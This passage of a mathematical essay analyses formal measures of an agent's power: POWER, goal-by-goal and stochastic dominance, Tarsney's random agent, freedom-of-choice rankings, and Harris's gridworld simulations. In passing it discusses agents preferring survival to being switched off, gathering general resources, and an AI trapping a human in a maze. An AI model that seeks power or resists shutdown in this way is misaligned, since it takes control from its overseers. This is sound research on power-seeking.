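Goal-by-goal dominance gives a further reason to subtract the starting state's reward. Suppose we kept that reward and compared optimal values $V^*_R$. Take any two distinct states and a goal that gives 1 for being in $s'$ and 0 for being anywhere else. An agent in $s$ needs at least one step to get to $s'$, so

$$V^*_R(s)\;\le\;\gamma\,V^*_R(s')\;<\;V^*_R(s').$$

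This goal favours $s'$, but a goal that rewards only being in $s$ favours $s$. So at any discount rate below 1, no two distinct states are ranked. For example, a prisoner in a cell and a free person holding the key to it would be unranked, because one possible goal is to be in that cell right now.

Leaving out the starting reward makes some rankings possible. For example, a room dominates another if it has doors onto all the same corridors plus one extra door. But delay still prevents many other rankings. Suppose $s$ leads only to $s'$, and $s'$ leads only to an outcome $o$ where the agent stays. From $s'$, all the weight falls on $o$, while from $s$ a share $1-\gamma$ falls on $s'$. Neither state dominates, because $s'$ is better under a goal that rewards only $o$ and $s$ is better under one that rewards only $s'$.

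### Long-run reward

The problem of delay disappears if only long-run reward counts. Suppose that from $s$ some policy reaches $s'$ with probability 1, after a possibly random number of steps $\tau$. The agent can travel to $s'$ and then follow the best policy from there. If no reward is negative, this gives

$$A_R(s,\gamma)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{\tau}]\,A_R(s',\gamma).$$

As $\gamma$ approaches 1, so does $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^\tau]$. With long-run reward, a state therefore dominates every state it can reach with certainty. This is nearly true for a patient agent, whose $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. If $\gamma=0.99$ and getting from $s$ to $s'$ takes ten steps, the value attainable from $s$ is at least 90% of that attainable from $s'$, whatever the goal. Turner and colleagues prove a similar bound for POWER: if two states can reach each other with certainty in one step and rewards lie between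 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$.

It follows that all states tie if the agent can get from any state to any other, so only irreversible moves can make states differ in long-run power. A move with a certain result never increases long-run power, because anything the agent could do after the move, it could already do by making the move first. Long-run power can therefore rise only when something uncertain turns out well. For example, someone who is certain to get rich if she tries already has the long-run power of a rich person.

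### S, T and the terminal state

In the running example, an agent in S can put weight 0.9 on any one of three outcomes, and the other 0.1 goes to the dead end. An agent in T puts all its weight on a fourth outcome. A goal that rewards only the fourth outcome gives T an attainable value of 1 and S a value of 0. A goal that rewards only the first outcome gives S 0.9 and T 0. S and T are therefore unranked, because the two goals order them differently.

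Adding outcomes beyond the junction isn't enough to rank S above T. With a thousand outcomes there instead of three, S would still be worth 0 to the goal that rewards only T's outcome, unless that outcome were among them. Even then, S would reach it with probability 0.9, while T reaches it for certain. The probability of the dead end would also have to be zero, since even a one-in-a-million chance would block the ranking.

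The example assumes that the dead end is worth 0 for every goal, which excludes goals that reward reaching it. Under this assumption, the junction dominates S because avoiding the dead end can't reduce value. If goals that reward the dead end were allowed, under one of them S would be worth 0.1 and the junction 0, so the two states would be unranked. The dead end and S would also be unranked.

Turner and colleagues observe that even a terminal state has maximal POWER under some reference distribution. In their small environment, the agent begins at a central state and can go left, go right or move directly to a terminal state. Under goal-by-goal dominance with long-run reward, the central state ranks above all the others because the agent can reach each of them from it with certainty. But the terminal state is unranked against every state on the left or right, because the agent can't reach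 it from those states. Similarly, a machine with a working off switch dominates one that is already off, but a machine that can't switch itself off doesn't. Turner and colleagues get a broader comparison with a kind of majority rule, counting the permuted versions of a distribution under which each state has more POWER.

### How few pairs the rule ranks

We can measure how sparse the ordering is in a simple case. Suppose there are $n$ final outcomes and each state is a non-empty *menu*, a set of outcomes from which the agent can pick any one and stay in it. The hull of a menu consists of all mixtures of its outcomes, so one menu dominates another exactly when it contains every outcome in the other.

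To count the ranked pairs, choose a menu $B$ and a subset $A$ of it. Each outcome has three possibilities: it belongs to both, to $B$ alone, or to neither. That makes $3^n$ pairs. We have to remove the $2^n$ pairs in which $A$ and $B$ are equal and the $2^n-1$ in which $A$ is empty and $B$ is not. There are $2^n-1$ menus in all, so the share of pairs that inclusion ranks is

$$\frac{3^n-2^{n+1}+1}{\tfrac12(2^n-1)(2^n-2)}.$$

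| Final outcomes | Menus | Ranked pairs | All pairs | Share ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 180 | 465 | 38.7% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 57,002 | 522,753 | 10.9% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 3,484,687,250 | 549,754,241,025 | 0.63% |

These counts, like the calculations for the tree below, come from the definitions and not from a published source. For large $n$, the share of menu pairs that are ranked is close to $2\,(3/4)^n$, so each extra outcome reduces it by about a quarter. Mid-sized menus are ranked against the fewest others. With 20 outcomes, a menu of ten is ranked against 2,045 of the 1,048,574 others, or about 0.2%.

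Counting every menu once is artificial, because the states of a real environment are connected by moves. For example, an agent that makes four irreversible either-or choices in a row, with each branch leading to different outcomes, faces a tree of 31 states, 16 of them final. With long-run reward, every state dominates every other state reachable from it, which ranks 98 of the 465 pairs, or 21%. But the agent never has to choose between the two states in any of these pairs. At each fork it chooses between two branches that share no outcome, and the rule never ranks such branches. Tarsney suspects that most real choices are of this kind, since each option tends to close off possibilities that another leaves open.

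### Which position an unknown agent would choose

Tarsney reaches much the same ordering by asking which of two positions we should expect an agent to choose if we know almost nothing about its goals. He models a position as the start of a finite decision tree, which offers the agent a set of lotteries over final outcomes. Since the agent can randomise, the set contains every mixture of those lotteries.

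His "random agent" maximises expected utility, breaks ties at random, and draws its utility function from a distribution that meets three conditions. Swapping the utilities of different outcomes must leave the probabilities unchanged, every region of possible utility functions must have positive probability, and the agent must have no chance of being indifferent between all outcomes. He then defines four relations between positions and claims a guarantee for each that is meant to hold for every such distribution.

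| Relation | Position P ranks above position Q if | Claimed guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | P offers every lottery that Q offers, and more | The agent is more likely to choose P |
| Interiority | Q's lotteries all lie strictly inside P's set | The agent chooses P with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | P includes Q's set after some relabelling of outcomes | The agent is at least as likely to choose P |
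| Permuted interiority | Q's set lies strictly inside P's after some relabelling | The agent is more likely to choose P |

Inclusion is goal-by-goal dominance applied to decision trees. No utility function ranks Q above P, and by the separating hyperplane theorem at least one ranks P strictly above Q. Small changes to that function preserve this strict ranking, so a region of utility functions shares it, and the random agent's utility function has a positive probability of lying in that region.

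Interiority makes a preference for P certain rather than just more likely, because P extends Q's possibilities in every direction. For example, suppose Q gives three outcomes a probability of 1/3 each, while P lets the agent raise any one of them to 1/2 and leaves 1/4 for each of the others. P's expected utility then exceeds Q's by a quarter of the difference between the best outcome's utility and the average utility of the three, which is positive unless the agent is indifferent among them. Tarsney points out that an agent that isn't indifferent will also run some risk to get to P. In this example, every such agent would accept up to a one-in-nine chance of its worst outcome.

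Tarsney uses these two relations to explain why agents supposedly want certain things whatever their goals. Once an agent is destroyed, only one lottery is available. If the agent could have produced that same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, the lotteries available under survival include it, so survival is at least as powerful by the inclusion relation. Free information never shrinks the set of available lotteries, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. Gaining general-purpose resources such as money might even satisfy interiority, though he admits that this requires a good deal of idealisation.

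The permuted relations are much broader, since they compare the range of lotteries available to the agent, regardless of which outcomes those lotteries favour. For menus, permuted inclusion amounts to counting outcomes. Permuted inclusion still can't rank S above T, because relabelling can turn T's certain outcome into one of S's outcomes, but S doesn't offer any outcome with certainty.

Permuted inclusion doesn't guarantee that the agent strictly favours the higher-ranked position. In Tarsney's example, Q gives three outcomes the probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while P offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 are swapped in P, it contains Q's lottery and one other. But every agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 chooses Q, and every agent with the opposite preference chooses P, so the agent is equally likely to choose either position.

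The weaker guarantee also seems to fail unless we restrict the relabelling. Tarsney's proof assumes that a random agent is as likely to prefer a set of lotteries to its relabelled version as the reverse. This is true if the relabelling only swaps outcomes in pairs, but it can be false if three outcomes rotate. Let P give outcomes 1, 2 and 3 the probabilities 0, 2/3 and 1/3, and let Q give them 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Each is a relabelling of the other, so the assumption implies that the agent is equally likely to prefer either. Suppose the agent values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0, and each outcome is equally likely to be the favourite. It chooses Q if the favourite is outcome 1 and P if it is outcome 2 or 3, so it chooses P two times in three. If the agent instead values one random outcome at 0 and the others at 1, it chooses Q two times in three. These distributions over the agent's values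 break the condition that every region has some probability, but permitted distributions come as close to them as we like.

Permuted interiority has the same problem. Let Q give three outcomes the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and let P offer all lotteries very close to 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. P ranks higher, yet an agent that hates just one outcome chooses Q in two of the three possible cases.

Turner and colleagues avoid this difficulty because their theorems allow only relabellings that swap states in pairs. But the restricted relation isn't transitive as a ranking of positions. Swapping one pair and then another can rotate three outcomes, so P may be comparable to a third position, and that position to Q, without P being comparable to Q.

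### No complete ranking predicts every choice

Tarsney concludes from a proof that a notion of power derived from first principles must either leave some pairs of states unranked or fail to predict choices. The proof compares two states in a case with three possible outcomes. In the first state, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving an even chance of the other two. In the second, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. An easy-to-please agent, which values one outcome at 0 and the others at 1, expects 1 from the first state and 4/5 from the second. A hard-to-please agent, which values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0, expects 1/2 from the first and 3/5 from the second. A random agent is therefore nearly certain to choose the first state under some distributions of goals and the second under others, so any ranking of the two will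 fail to predict choices for some distributions.

He considers one natural numerical measure, the highest probability the agent can give to an event (a set of outcomes), averaged over all events. Here it is 0.6875 for the position that can rule out an outcome and 0.65 for the position that can raise the probability of one. The measure therefore ranks the first position higher, which is the wrong prediction for every agent with a single loved outcome.

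The ordering is more useful near the top. An agent with *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, can choose any possible lottery, so its position ranks above every other by inclusion. Tarsney argues that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because expected utility changes only gradually as the available lotteries change. He therefore expects power to predict behaviour better if agents have a real chance of nearly absolute power, and worse if many parties compete and gaining power means giving up other things.

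### Menus and freedom of choice

Economists who study freedom of choice have studied the menu version of this problem for decades. In *Notes on Effective Freedom* (2010), which dates from 1993, Foster says that one menu offers at least as much effective freedom as another if, for each preference in a given collection, it contains an option at least as good, by that preference, as everything in the other menu. This is goal-by-goal dominance, with preferences as the goals. His later survey, *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (2010), notes that the rule becomes set inclusion when the collection contains every possible preference, and a complete ranking when it contains only one.

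His examples show how much a little knowledge about preferences can add. Kamala sometimes wants films with many dance scenes and few fights, and sometimes the reverse. Her two preferences rank four films in opposite orders, so no film is better than another under both. But the two films at the extremes, taken together, dominate the two in the middle, because one of them ranks first under each preference.

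In another of Foster's examples, there are three good options and three bad ones, and we know only that every preference puts each good option above each bad one. Any menu with a good option then dominates any menu without one, and between two menus with good options, only the good options matter. This ranks 70% of the 1,953 pairs of menus (counting ties as ranked), compared with 31% for inclusion alone.

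One might wonder why options that nobody ends up choosing should have any value. Kreps (1979) answered that people may not know what they will want when the time comes. *Closure operators* (2022) restates his two conditions on a complete ranking of menus. Adding options never makes a menu worse, and if adding certain options to a menu brings no benefit, adding them to a larger menu that contains it brings none either. A person whose ranking meets both conditions behaves as if she had a list of possible future tastes $u_1,\dots,u_m$ and valued a menu $A$ at

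$$U(A)=\sum_{k=1}^{m}\max_{x\in A}u_k(x).$$

If we replace tastes with goals, Kreps's formula for the value of a menu gives its POWER, apart from a scaling factor. But Kreps starts with a person who can already rank every menu and infers her tastes from that ranking. Someone who doesn't know how to rank the menus can't use his result to find out which tastes to include.

Pattanaik and Xu (1990) tried to measure freedom without using preferences at all. They proposed three conditions:

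1. Any two menus with a single option offer equal freedom, since neither offers a choice.
2. A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change how they compare.

Together these conditions imply that freedom is just the number of options. By the first condition, $\{a\}$ ties with $\{c\}$ and $\{b\}$ ties with $\{d\}$. Adding $b$ to both menus in the first pair and $c$ to both in the second shows that $\{a,b\}$ ties with $\{c,b\}$, which ties with $\{c,d\}$. Repeating this argument shows that all menus of the same size tie. A larger menu contains one the same size as the smaller menu, and the other two conditions imply that the extra options give the larger menu more freedom.

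Pattanaik and Xu themselves call this principle naive. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) repeats their example of a traveller who can already take a blue car. Offering her a red car too hardly increases her freedom, but it raises the count as much as offering a train would. In a 2000 paper, Pattanaik and Xu added a measure of how similar the options are.

Set inclusion satisfies the second and third conditions but fails the first, because it leaves $\{a\}$ and $\{b\}$ unranked instead of tied. The first condition turns having no reason to rank two options into a judgement that they are equal, and this accounts for the whole difference between a sparse ordering and a complete one. Foster also identifies it as the crucial condition, because if the others are weakened, the remaining rankings still depend only on the number of options, though they may treat all numbers above some limit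 as equal.

### The case for silence

This difference gives us a reason to accept that many states are unranked. If neither of two states dominates the other, one goal favours the first and another favours the second, and we can usually name both goals. To rank the states anyway, we would need to know or assume something about which goals matter. Tarsney accepts leaving such states unranked, and compares the strict relations to theorems about free information or infinitely repeated games, which are useful even though no real situation quite fits them.

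One objection to relying on set inclusion alone is that it leaves many pairs of menus unranked. Foster describes it as suffering from "severe incompleteness", although he also complains of the "profound arbitrariness" of counting. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* finds inclusion very compelling where it applies, but uses a version of counting because it so often doesn't. If a complete ranking of menus is unavoidable, counting is, in a precise sense, the one whose implied choices come closest to those based on inclusion alone, as *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* (2023) shows.

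Leaving two states unranked is most defensible when somebody might actually have the goals favoring each state. It is much less defensible when a state with a thousand possible outcomes goes unranked against a state with one, just because a single goal rewards only that one outcome. That goal plays the same role as the judge who wanted one dollar and refused a 99% chance of a million.

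## Comparing the distribution of attainable value over goals

Under goal-by-goal dominance, a single goal can prevent us from ranking two states, even if almost nobody would ever have that goal. We can avoid this by drawing the goal at random from the reference distribution. The attainable value of a state is then a random number, and its distribution is the state's *value distribution*. This is the same kind of object as a lottery over money, so the rules for comparing lotteries apply directly. The results and figures below without a named source follow from the definitions.

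### First-order dominance

State $s$ first-order stochastically dominates $s'$ if, for every threshold $t$, the share of goals with attainable value above $t$ is at least as large at $s$ as at $s'$. The reference distribution over goals determines these shares.

When there are finitely many goals with equal weights, we can run the test by sorting. List the attainable values at each state from highest to lowest. Then $s$ dominates if its best-served goal does at least as well as the best-served goal at $s'$, its second-best does at least as well as the second-best, and so on down the list. Goals in the same position on the two lists need not be the same goal. Take three goals with these attainable values:

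| Goal | $s$ | $s'$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The sorted lists are 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 for $s$ and 0.8, 0.4, 0.1 for $s'$, so $s$ first-order stochastically dominates $s'$. It does not dominate goal by goal, because $s'$ has the higher attainable value for the second and third goals.

Goal-by-goal dominance implies first-order dominance under any reference distribution. The proof uses the coupling form of first-order dominance, with the same randomly drawn goal $R$ for both states. If $s$ dominates $s'$ goal by goal, then $A_R(s)\ge A_R(s')$ on every draw. These two random numbers have the distributions being compared, so they form the required coupling. Conversely, if first-order dominance holds under *every* reference distribution, it holds under those that put all their weight on one goal, which gives goal-by-goal dominance. First-order dominance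 can therefore rank more pairs of states only because it fixes a reference distribution.

Calling $s$ the more powerful state makes sense if the agent doesn't yet know its goal, even though two goals out of three favour $s'$. In a series of posts about POWER, Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, imagines an agent that will have some goal later but doesn't yet know which. Such an agent has good reason to choose $s$, though it will usually wish it had chosen $s'$ once it learns its goal.

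Turner and colleagues describe an environment with a similar split, in which seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions. Their explanation is that POWER depends on the mean of optimal value, while the probability that an action is optimal depends on something more like the median. In the three-goal example, though, $s$ has both the higher mean and the higher median. The split arises there because predicting choices requires knowing which goal gets which value, and a value distribution doesn't include that information.

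### What the ranking depends on

One lottery first-order dominates another when everyone with an increasing utility function ranks it at least as high. When we compare states, the utility function describes how much each level of attainable value is worth. One person may care about the average over goals, another about the share of goals that reach 0.5, and a third mostly about the goals that do worst. If $s$ first-order dominates another state, they all rank $s$ at least as high. Dominance also still holds if we apply the same increasing rescaling of attainable value to every goal.

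First-order dominance may not survive if we rescale one goal and leave the others alone. Suppose we replace each reward $r$ under the first goal by $0.2+r/10$. An agent with that goal would behave as before, and the goal still favours $s$, but its attainable values are now 0.29 at $s$ and 0.21 at $s'$. The sorted lists become 0.5, 0.29, 0.2 for $s$ and 0.8, 0.4, 0.21 for $s'$, so now $s'$ dominates. Unlike goal-by-goal dominance, first-order dominance compares values from different goals, so anyone who uses it needs a reason to think that equal numbers mean equal success. The convention of putting every reward between 0 and 1 doesn't supply one.

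The choice of reference distribution can also reverse a ranking, even among distributions that treat all outcomes alike. In one of Tarsney's two positions, the agent can rule out an outcome, and in the other it can make an outcome more likely. The first is worth more to every easy-to-please agent and the second to every hard-to-please agent, so the order in which first-order dominance ranks them depends on which kind of agent the reference distribution describes.

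### Relabelled copies

Some rankings hold for every reference distribution that stays the same however we relabel the states. Examples include distributions where rewards are independent and identically distributed across states, or where one state is chosen uniformly at random to be the agent's favourite.

Let $H(s)$ be, as before, the set of all mixtures of visit distributions achievable from $s$. Let $\varphi$ be a relabelling of the states, and for a visit distribution $d$, let $\varphi d$ give the state $\varphi(x)$ the weight that $d$ gives $x$. Suppose that $H(s)$ contains $\varphi d$ for every $d$ in $H(s')$, so that the options at $s$ include a relabelled copy of the options at $s'$. Then for any goal $R$,

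$$A_R(s)=\max_{d\in H(s)}\sum_x d(x)R(x)\;\ge\;\max_{d\in H(s')}\sum_x d(x)\,R(\varphi(x))=A_{R\circ\varphi}(s').$$

Here $R\circ\varphi$ is the goal that gives each state $x$ the reward that $R$ gives $\varphi(x)$. If the reference distribution treats states alike, $R\circ\varphi$ has the same distribution as $R$, so $A_{R\circ\varphi}(s')$ has the value distribution of $s'$. As before, $A_R(s)$ has the value distribution of $s$ and is never below $A_{R\circ\varphi}(s')$, so $s$ first-order stochastically dominates $s'$.

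The same proof works if the distribution is symmetric across only some states, provided the relabelling moves only those states. This covers the running example, in which the dead end always has a reward of 0.

Turner and colleagues prove a theorem with a similar condition. If $s$ contains a copy of the options at $s'$, then among the permuted versions of any bounded reference distribution, at least as many give $s$ more POWER than $s'$ as give it less. When the distribution treats all states alike, its permuted versions are all the same, so $s$ has at least as much POWER as $s'$. The proof above extends this result from the average to the whole value distribution. It also allows any relabelling, while their theorem allows only those that swap states in pairs.

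Rotations are a problem for Tarsney's claims about choice, but not for comparing distributions of attainable value. In the earlier example, one position gives three outcomes the probabilities 0, 2/3 and 1/3, and the other gives them 2/3, 1/3 and 0. For an agent with one randomly chosen favourite, attainable value in both positions is equally likely to be 0, 1/3 or 2/3, so first-order dominance ranks the two positions equally.

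### Ranking menus by size

For menus of final outcomes, the ranking is complete. Suppose that rewards are independent and identically distributed, and that a single outcome's reward is at most $t$ with probability $p$. With long-run reward, the attainable value of a menu of $k$ outcomes is the best of $k$ draws, and it exceeds $t$ with probability

$$1-p^k.$$

This rises with $k$ for every $t$ (or stays the same where $p$ is 0 or 1), so a larger menu always dominates a smaller one, and menus of equal size tie. It doesn't matter which outcomes they contain or whether they overlap. Even without independence, a larger menu dominates under every distribution that treats outcomes alike, because it always contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one.

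| Final outcomes | Pairs of menus ranked by inclusion | Ranked by first order | Tied by first order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38.7% | 76.3% | 23.7% |
| 10 | 10.9% | 82.4% | 17.6% |
| 20 | 0.63% | 87.5% | 12.5% |

This is the counting rule that Pattanaik and Xu derived and then called naive, and the objection about the red and blue cars applies to it. If rewards are independent, a traveller might love red cars and hate blue ones, so adding a second car counts for as much as adding a train. A reference distribution that always gives the two cars the same reward solves this problem, because adding the red car then changes nothing. But this distribution no longer treats outcomes alike, and someone has to decide which outcomes resemble each other.

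Counting also depends on how finely a modeller divides the world into states. If she splits one outcome into two that differ only in the position of a clock hand, the count rises. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* measures human power using a list of possible goals, and acknowledges the related problem that the list may include many variations of some goals and few of others. One remedy it considers is to make each state of the world model a goal. This removes the need for a separate list, but the measure still depends on how the model divides up the world.

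### S and T by second order

In the running example, the junction offers a choice of three outcomes and T offers one, so the junction first-order dominates T. S does not, because its one-in-ten chance of reaching the dead end keeps its value at or below 0.9, while the outcome beyond T is worth more than 0.95 for 5% of goals. S still would not dominate T if the dead end had a random reward, because S would then be worth more than 0.95 for only about 4% of goals.

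A simplified version with four equally weighted goals, each rewarding one of the four outcomes, shows how the other rules work. The sorted attainable values are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0 at S and 1, 0, 0, 0 at T. S fails to first-order dominate T only because the highest value is greater at T.

Second-order dominance compares running totals of attainable value, starting from the goal with the lowest value. The totals are 0, 0.9, 1.8, 2.7 for S and 0, 0, 0, 1 for T, so S dominates. The increasing convex order compares running totals starting from the goal with the highest value. T is ahead after one goal, by 1 to 0.9, but S is ahead after two, by 1.8 to 1, so this order does not rank them.

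The same happens with independent uniform rewards. The cumulative distributions are

$$F_S(x)=\left(\frac{x}{0.9}\right)^3\ \text{for }x\le0.9,\qquad F_S(x)=1\ \text{for }x>0.9,\qquad F_T(x)=x.$$

$F_S$ is lower than $F_T$ up to $x=\sqrt{0.729}\approx0.854$ and higher from there to 1. For $t$ up to 0.9, the accumulated gap in favour of S is

$$D(t)=\int_0^t\bigl(F_T(x)-F_S(x)\bigr)\,dx=\frac{t^2}{2}-\frac{t^4}{2.916}.$$

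It rises to 0.182 at $t\approx0.854$, then falls to 0.175 at $t=1$, the difference between the means of 0.675 and 0.5. It is never negative, so S dominates T by second order. (The stretch that counts against S is only about 4% of the whole area between the curves.)

For the increasing convex order, we compare the expected excess over each threshold. At a threshold of 0, it is 0.675 for S and 0.5 for T. At 0.8, it is about 0.0155 for S and 0.02 for T. S has the larger expected excess at thresholds below about 0.764 and T has the larger above that, so neither dominates the other in this order.

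Averages over goals show the same thing. The average attainable value over the tenth of goals with the lowest values at each state is 0.31 at S and 0.05 at T. Over the tenth with the highest values at each state, it is 0.88 at S and 0.95 at T. T's average is also higher over the top fifth or quarter, but stops being higher at about the top 30%.

So all judges with concave functions prefer S, while those with convex functions disagree with one another. Unlike the first-order rankings, these preferences depend on the scale of attainable value. For instance, if we replaced attainable value by its ninth power, T would have the higher mean (0.1 against 0.097), so S would no longer dominate T by second order.

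### Reliability or breadth

Concave functions give extra weight to raising attainable value for the goals where it is lowest, and convex functions to raising it where it is already high. It isn't obvious which suits power. *A Fair Objective* argues for convexity. It considers an AI system that tries to increase people's power without knowing what they want. A goal is a set of states that would count as success for a person. Her capability $C_g(s)$ is the discounted probability that she reaches goal $g$ from state $s$, given a model of how people behave. Capability differs from attainable value because the model can include people's mistakes.

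The paper proposes seven axioms for combining these capabilities into one person's power:

1. Only the levels of capability matter, not which goals have them.
2. Power is continuous and rises whenever any capability rises.
3. Goals with the same capability in both states don't affect the comparison.
4. Adding a goal that the person can't reach changes nothing.
5. Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.
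6. Discounting all capabilities by the same factor doesn't change how states compare.
7. When two environments don't interact and each goal combines one from each, power in the two together is the sum of power in each.

The fifth is the *reliability preference*. Together the axioms imply that power, measured in bits, is

$$I(s)=\log_2\sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta}\qquad\text{with }\zeta>1.$$

The first four axioms imply that power depends on a sum $\sum_g f(C_g)$, where $f$ is increasing and $f(0)=0$. The fifth requires the sum to rise when two capabilities move further apart, so $f$ must be strictly convex. The sixth restricts $f$ to powers, $f(x)=x^\zeta$, up to a constant factor. The seventh leads to taking the logarithm of the sum, because the probability of achieving two independent things is a product, and logarithms turn products into sums. A person who can choose any one of $k$ goals with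 certainty has $\log_2k$ bits of power, so this measure also ranks menus by size.

Any measure that satisfies the first two axioms respects first-order dominance between lists of capabilities. Only the fifth axiom requires convexity. The others also allow $\zeta=1/2$, which is concave, and $\zeta=1$, which gives a plain total.

The paper illustrates the fifth axiom with an example in which someone who can choose between two certain outcomes is more powerful than someone who can choose between two coin tosses. Suppose there are four outcomes, each a goal, and the first toss decides between outcomes 1 and 2 and the second between outcomes 3 and 4. The capabilities are 1, 1, 0, 0 for the certain choice and 1/2 for every goal with the tosses, so the totals are equal. With $\zeta=2$, the certain choice has 1 bit of power and the tosses have 0, but any concave function ranks the tosses higher.

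Most people would probably agree that the certain choice gives more power, but we don't need a convex function to get this result. Suppose that every set of outcomes is a goal, including broad ones such as "outcome 1 or 3". There are then 16 goals. The certain choice guarantees 12 of them and gives no chance of the other four, for an average of 0.75. The tosses can guarantee seven, give an even chance of each of eight others and give no chance of the last, for an average of 0.6875. The certain choice now has the higher plain average, and it also scores higher under a mildly concave function such as $C^{0.8}$. The example therefore supports convexity only if goals are single outcomes.

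The paper suggests setting $\zeta=2$, partly for symmetry. If a person controls which of $k$ outcomes occurs, the formula gives her $\log_2k$ bits. If the outcome is uniformly random whatever she does, it gives her $(1-\zeta)\log_2k$. On the paper's view, nature has all the power in the second case, so the second value should be the negative of the first, which requires $\zeta=2$. But if one outcome is certain whatever she does, the formula gives her 0 bits. A person who can't influence anything therefore counts as more powerful if her fate is predictable, whereas with $\zeta=1$ she has 0 bits either way. That seems like a reason against convexity, since predictability isn't control.

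A comment on Harris's post suggests a different argument for convexity. A superhuman machine built only to make paperclips might be hopeless at everything else, yet we would still call it powerful. Harris replies that such a machine would first gather resources useful for many goals and then spend them on paperclips, ending with no POWER at all. This answers the objection for the first phase, but most people would still consider the machine powerful in the second, when it would count as powerful only under a measure that gives a lot of weight to a few well-served goals. In the limiting case, where only the best-served goal counts, the measure becomes useless, because any state that leads to some outcome with certainty, including being shut down, serves one goal perfectly.

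Caution is a weaker argument for concavity than it seems. The argument is that an agent that doesn't know its goal should insure against having one that its position serves badly. But suppose you will need one of the four outcomes and don't yet know which. With the certain choice, there is an even chance that yours is available, while with the tosses it is always available but you have only an even chance of getting it. You succeed half the time either way, so if you care only about success, you should be indifferent. Attainable value already averages over chance events in the environment, so applying a concave function to it treats uncertainty about the goal differently from uncertainty about the world.

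Concavity makes more sense when the goals belong to different people, for example when we compare designs for a library that many readers will use. A reader whose needs it never meets gains nothing from how well it serves the others. *A Fair Objective* itself makes this distinction. Across people, it requires that a transfer of power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one is an improvement, and it combines individual powers as

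$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_h2^{-\xi I_h(s)},$$

where $h$ ranges over people and $\xi>0$ sets the aversion to inequality. With $\xi=2$, if one person falls from 1 bit to 0, no increase for three others who started with 1 bit can make up for it.

Switching from a concave to a convex function does not necessarily change the ranking of S and T. Averaging the square of attainable value over the uniform reference distribution gives 0.486 for S and 0.333 for T. T ranks above S only when $\zeta$ exceeds about 8.6.

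Convexity has a larger effect when people make mistakes. *A Fair Objective* considers a person who faces $k$ options, exactly one of which achieves her goal, and who picks the right one with probability $e^\beta/(e^\beta+k-1)$. A higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. Her power is greatest at about

$$k=\frac{e^\beta-1}{\zeta-1}$$

options. With $\beta=3$ and $\zeta=2$, this is about 19 options and 2.4 bits, and with 100 options she has only 1.5 bits. With $\zeta=1$, by contrast, more options always mean more power. So the ranking of menus by size assumes either an agent that never picks wrongly or a measure that doesn't penalise unreliability.

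### Gridworld experiments

Harris estimated POWER in *gridworlds*, simple environments in which an agent moves between cells or stays where it is, by sampling many reward functions and calculating the optimal policy for each. Each cell's reward was drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. On a three-by-three grid, POWER is highest in the central cell. In a maze with 31 open cells, a very short-sighted agent has the most POWER at junctions, less in corridors and the least at dead ends. A far-sighted agent has the most POWER in a few cells near the middle.

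These maps show only each cell's average over the sampled goals. They don't show how widely attainable value varies from goal to goal, so we can't use them to determine whether one cell has first- or second-order stochastic dominance over another.

As $\gamma$ approaches 0, the agent becomes so short-sighted that only the next cell's reward matters. It can choose between two cells at a dead end (staying or going back), three in a corridor and at least four at a junction. Attainable value is the best of these draws, so its mean is 2/3 at a dead end, 3/4 in a corridor and at least 4/5 at a junction. By the argument for menus, junctions first-order dominate corridors, and corridors first-order dominate dead ends. Harris's ranking of these cells therefore holds for the whole value distribution in this limit, not just for the mean.

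Cells still differ in POWER when agents are far-sighted, but only slightly. Harris varied $\gamma$ from 0.01 to 0.99. Turner and colleagues' bound for states that can reach each other in one step implies that neighbouring cells differ in POWER by at most 0.01 when $\gamma=0.99$. The colours on each map run from that map's lowest value to its highest, so they don't show how small the gap is. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, every cell's attainable value approaches the best reward in the maze, so the value distributions converge. At intermediate values of $\gamma$, it isn't clear whether the central cells' distributions first-order dominate the others or only have higher means.

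Harris also remarks that POWER always increases with the planning horizon, which is true in these grids because the agent can stay in any cell. The best continuation from a cell is then at least as good as staying there, so giving more weight to later rewards can't reduce attainable value. This holds for every goal, so for any given cell, a more patient agent's value distribution first-order stochastically dominates a less patient agent's. The remark isn't true in general. For the agent that has to return immediately from a neighbouring state, POWER falls from 2/3 to 7/12 as it becomes more patient.

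In a later post, Harris put two agents in the maze, one representing a human and the other an AI system that learns much faster. Even though their goals were statistically independent, positions with high POWER for one tended to have low POWER for the other. Forbidding them to share a cell weakened this conflict when they were short-sighted, because both then did better by keeping apart, but worsened it when they were far-sighted, because the AI could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. However, some of the conflict may arise because each agent's rewards depended on both agents' positions. Harris says the conclusions are based on anecdotal examples, not a systematic study.

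The negative correlation in these experiments is between the two agents' averages across positions. It doesn't show whether the trapped human loses a little for most goals or a lot for a few, and concave and convex functions would treat those losses differently. Gladstone AI has released the code for estimating POWER as POWERplay. Since the method calculates a value for every sampled goal before averaging, a researcher could presumably keep those values and plot their distribution for each cell.

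## Almost-dominance between value distributions, with numbers

S fails to first-order dominate T only because T does better at the highest levels of attainable value. The violation ratio compares T's advantage there with S's total advantage elsewhere. Figures and arguments below that have no named source follow from the definitions.

### The violation ratio for S and T

With independent uniform rewards, the cumulative distributions, $(x/0.9)^3$ for S and $x$ for T, cross at about 0.854. The area in S's favour lies below that point:

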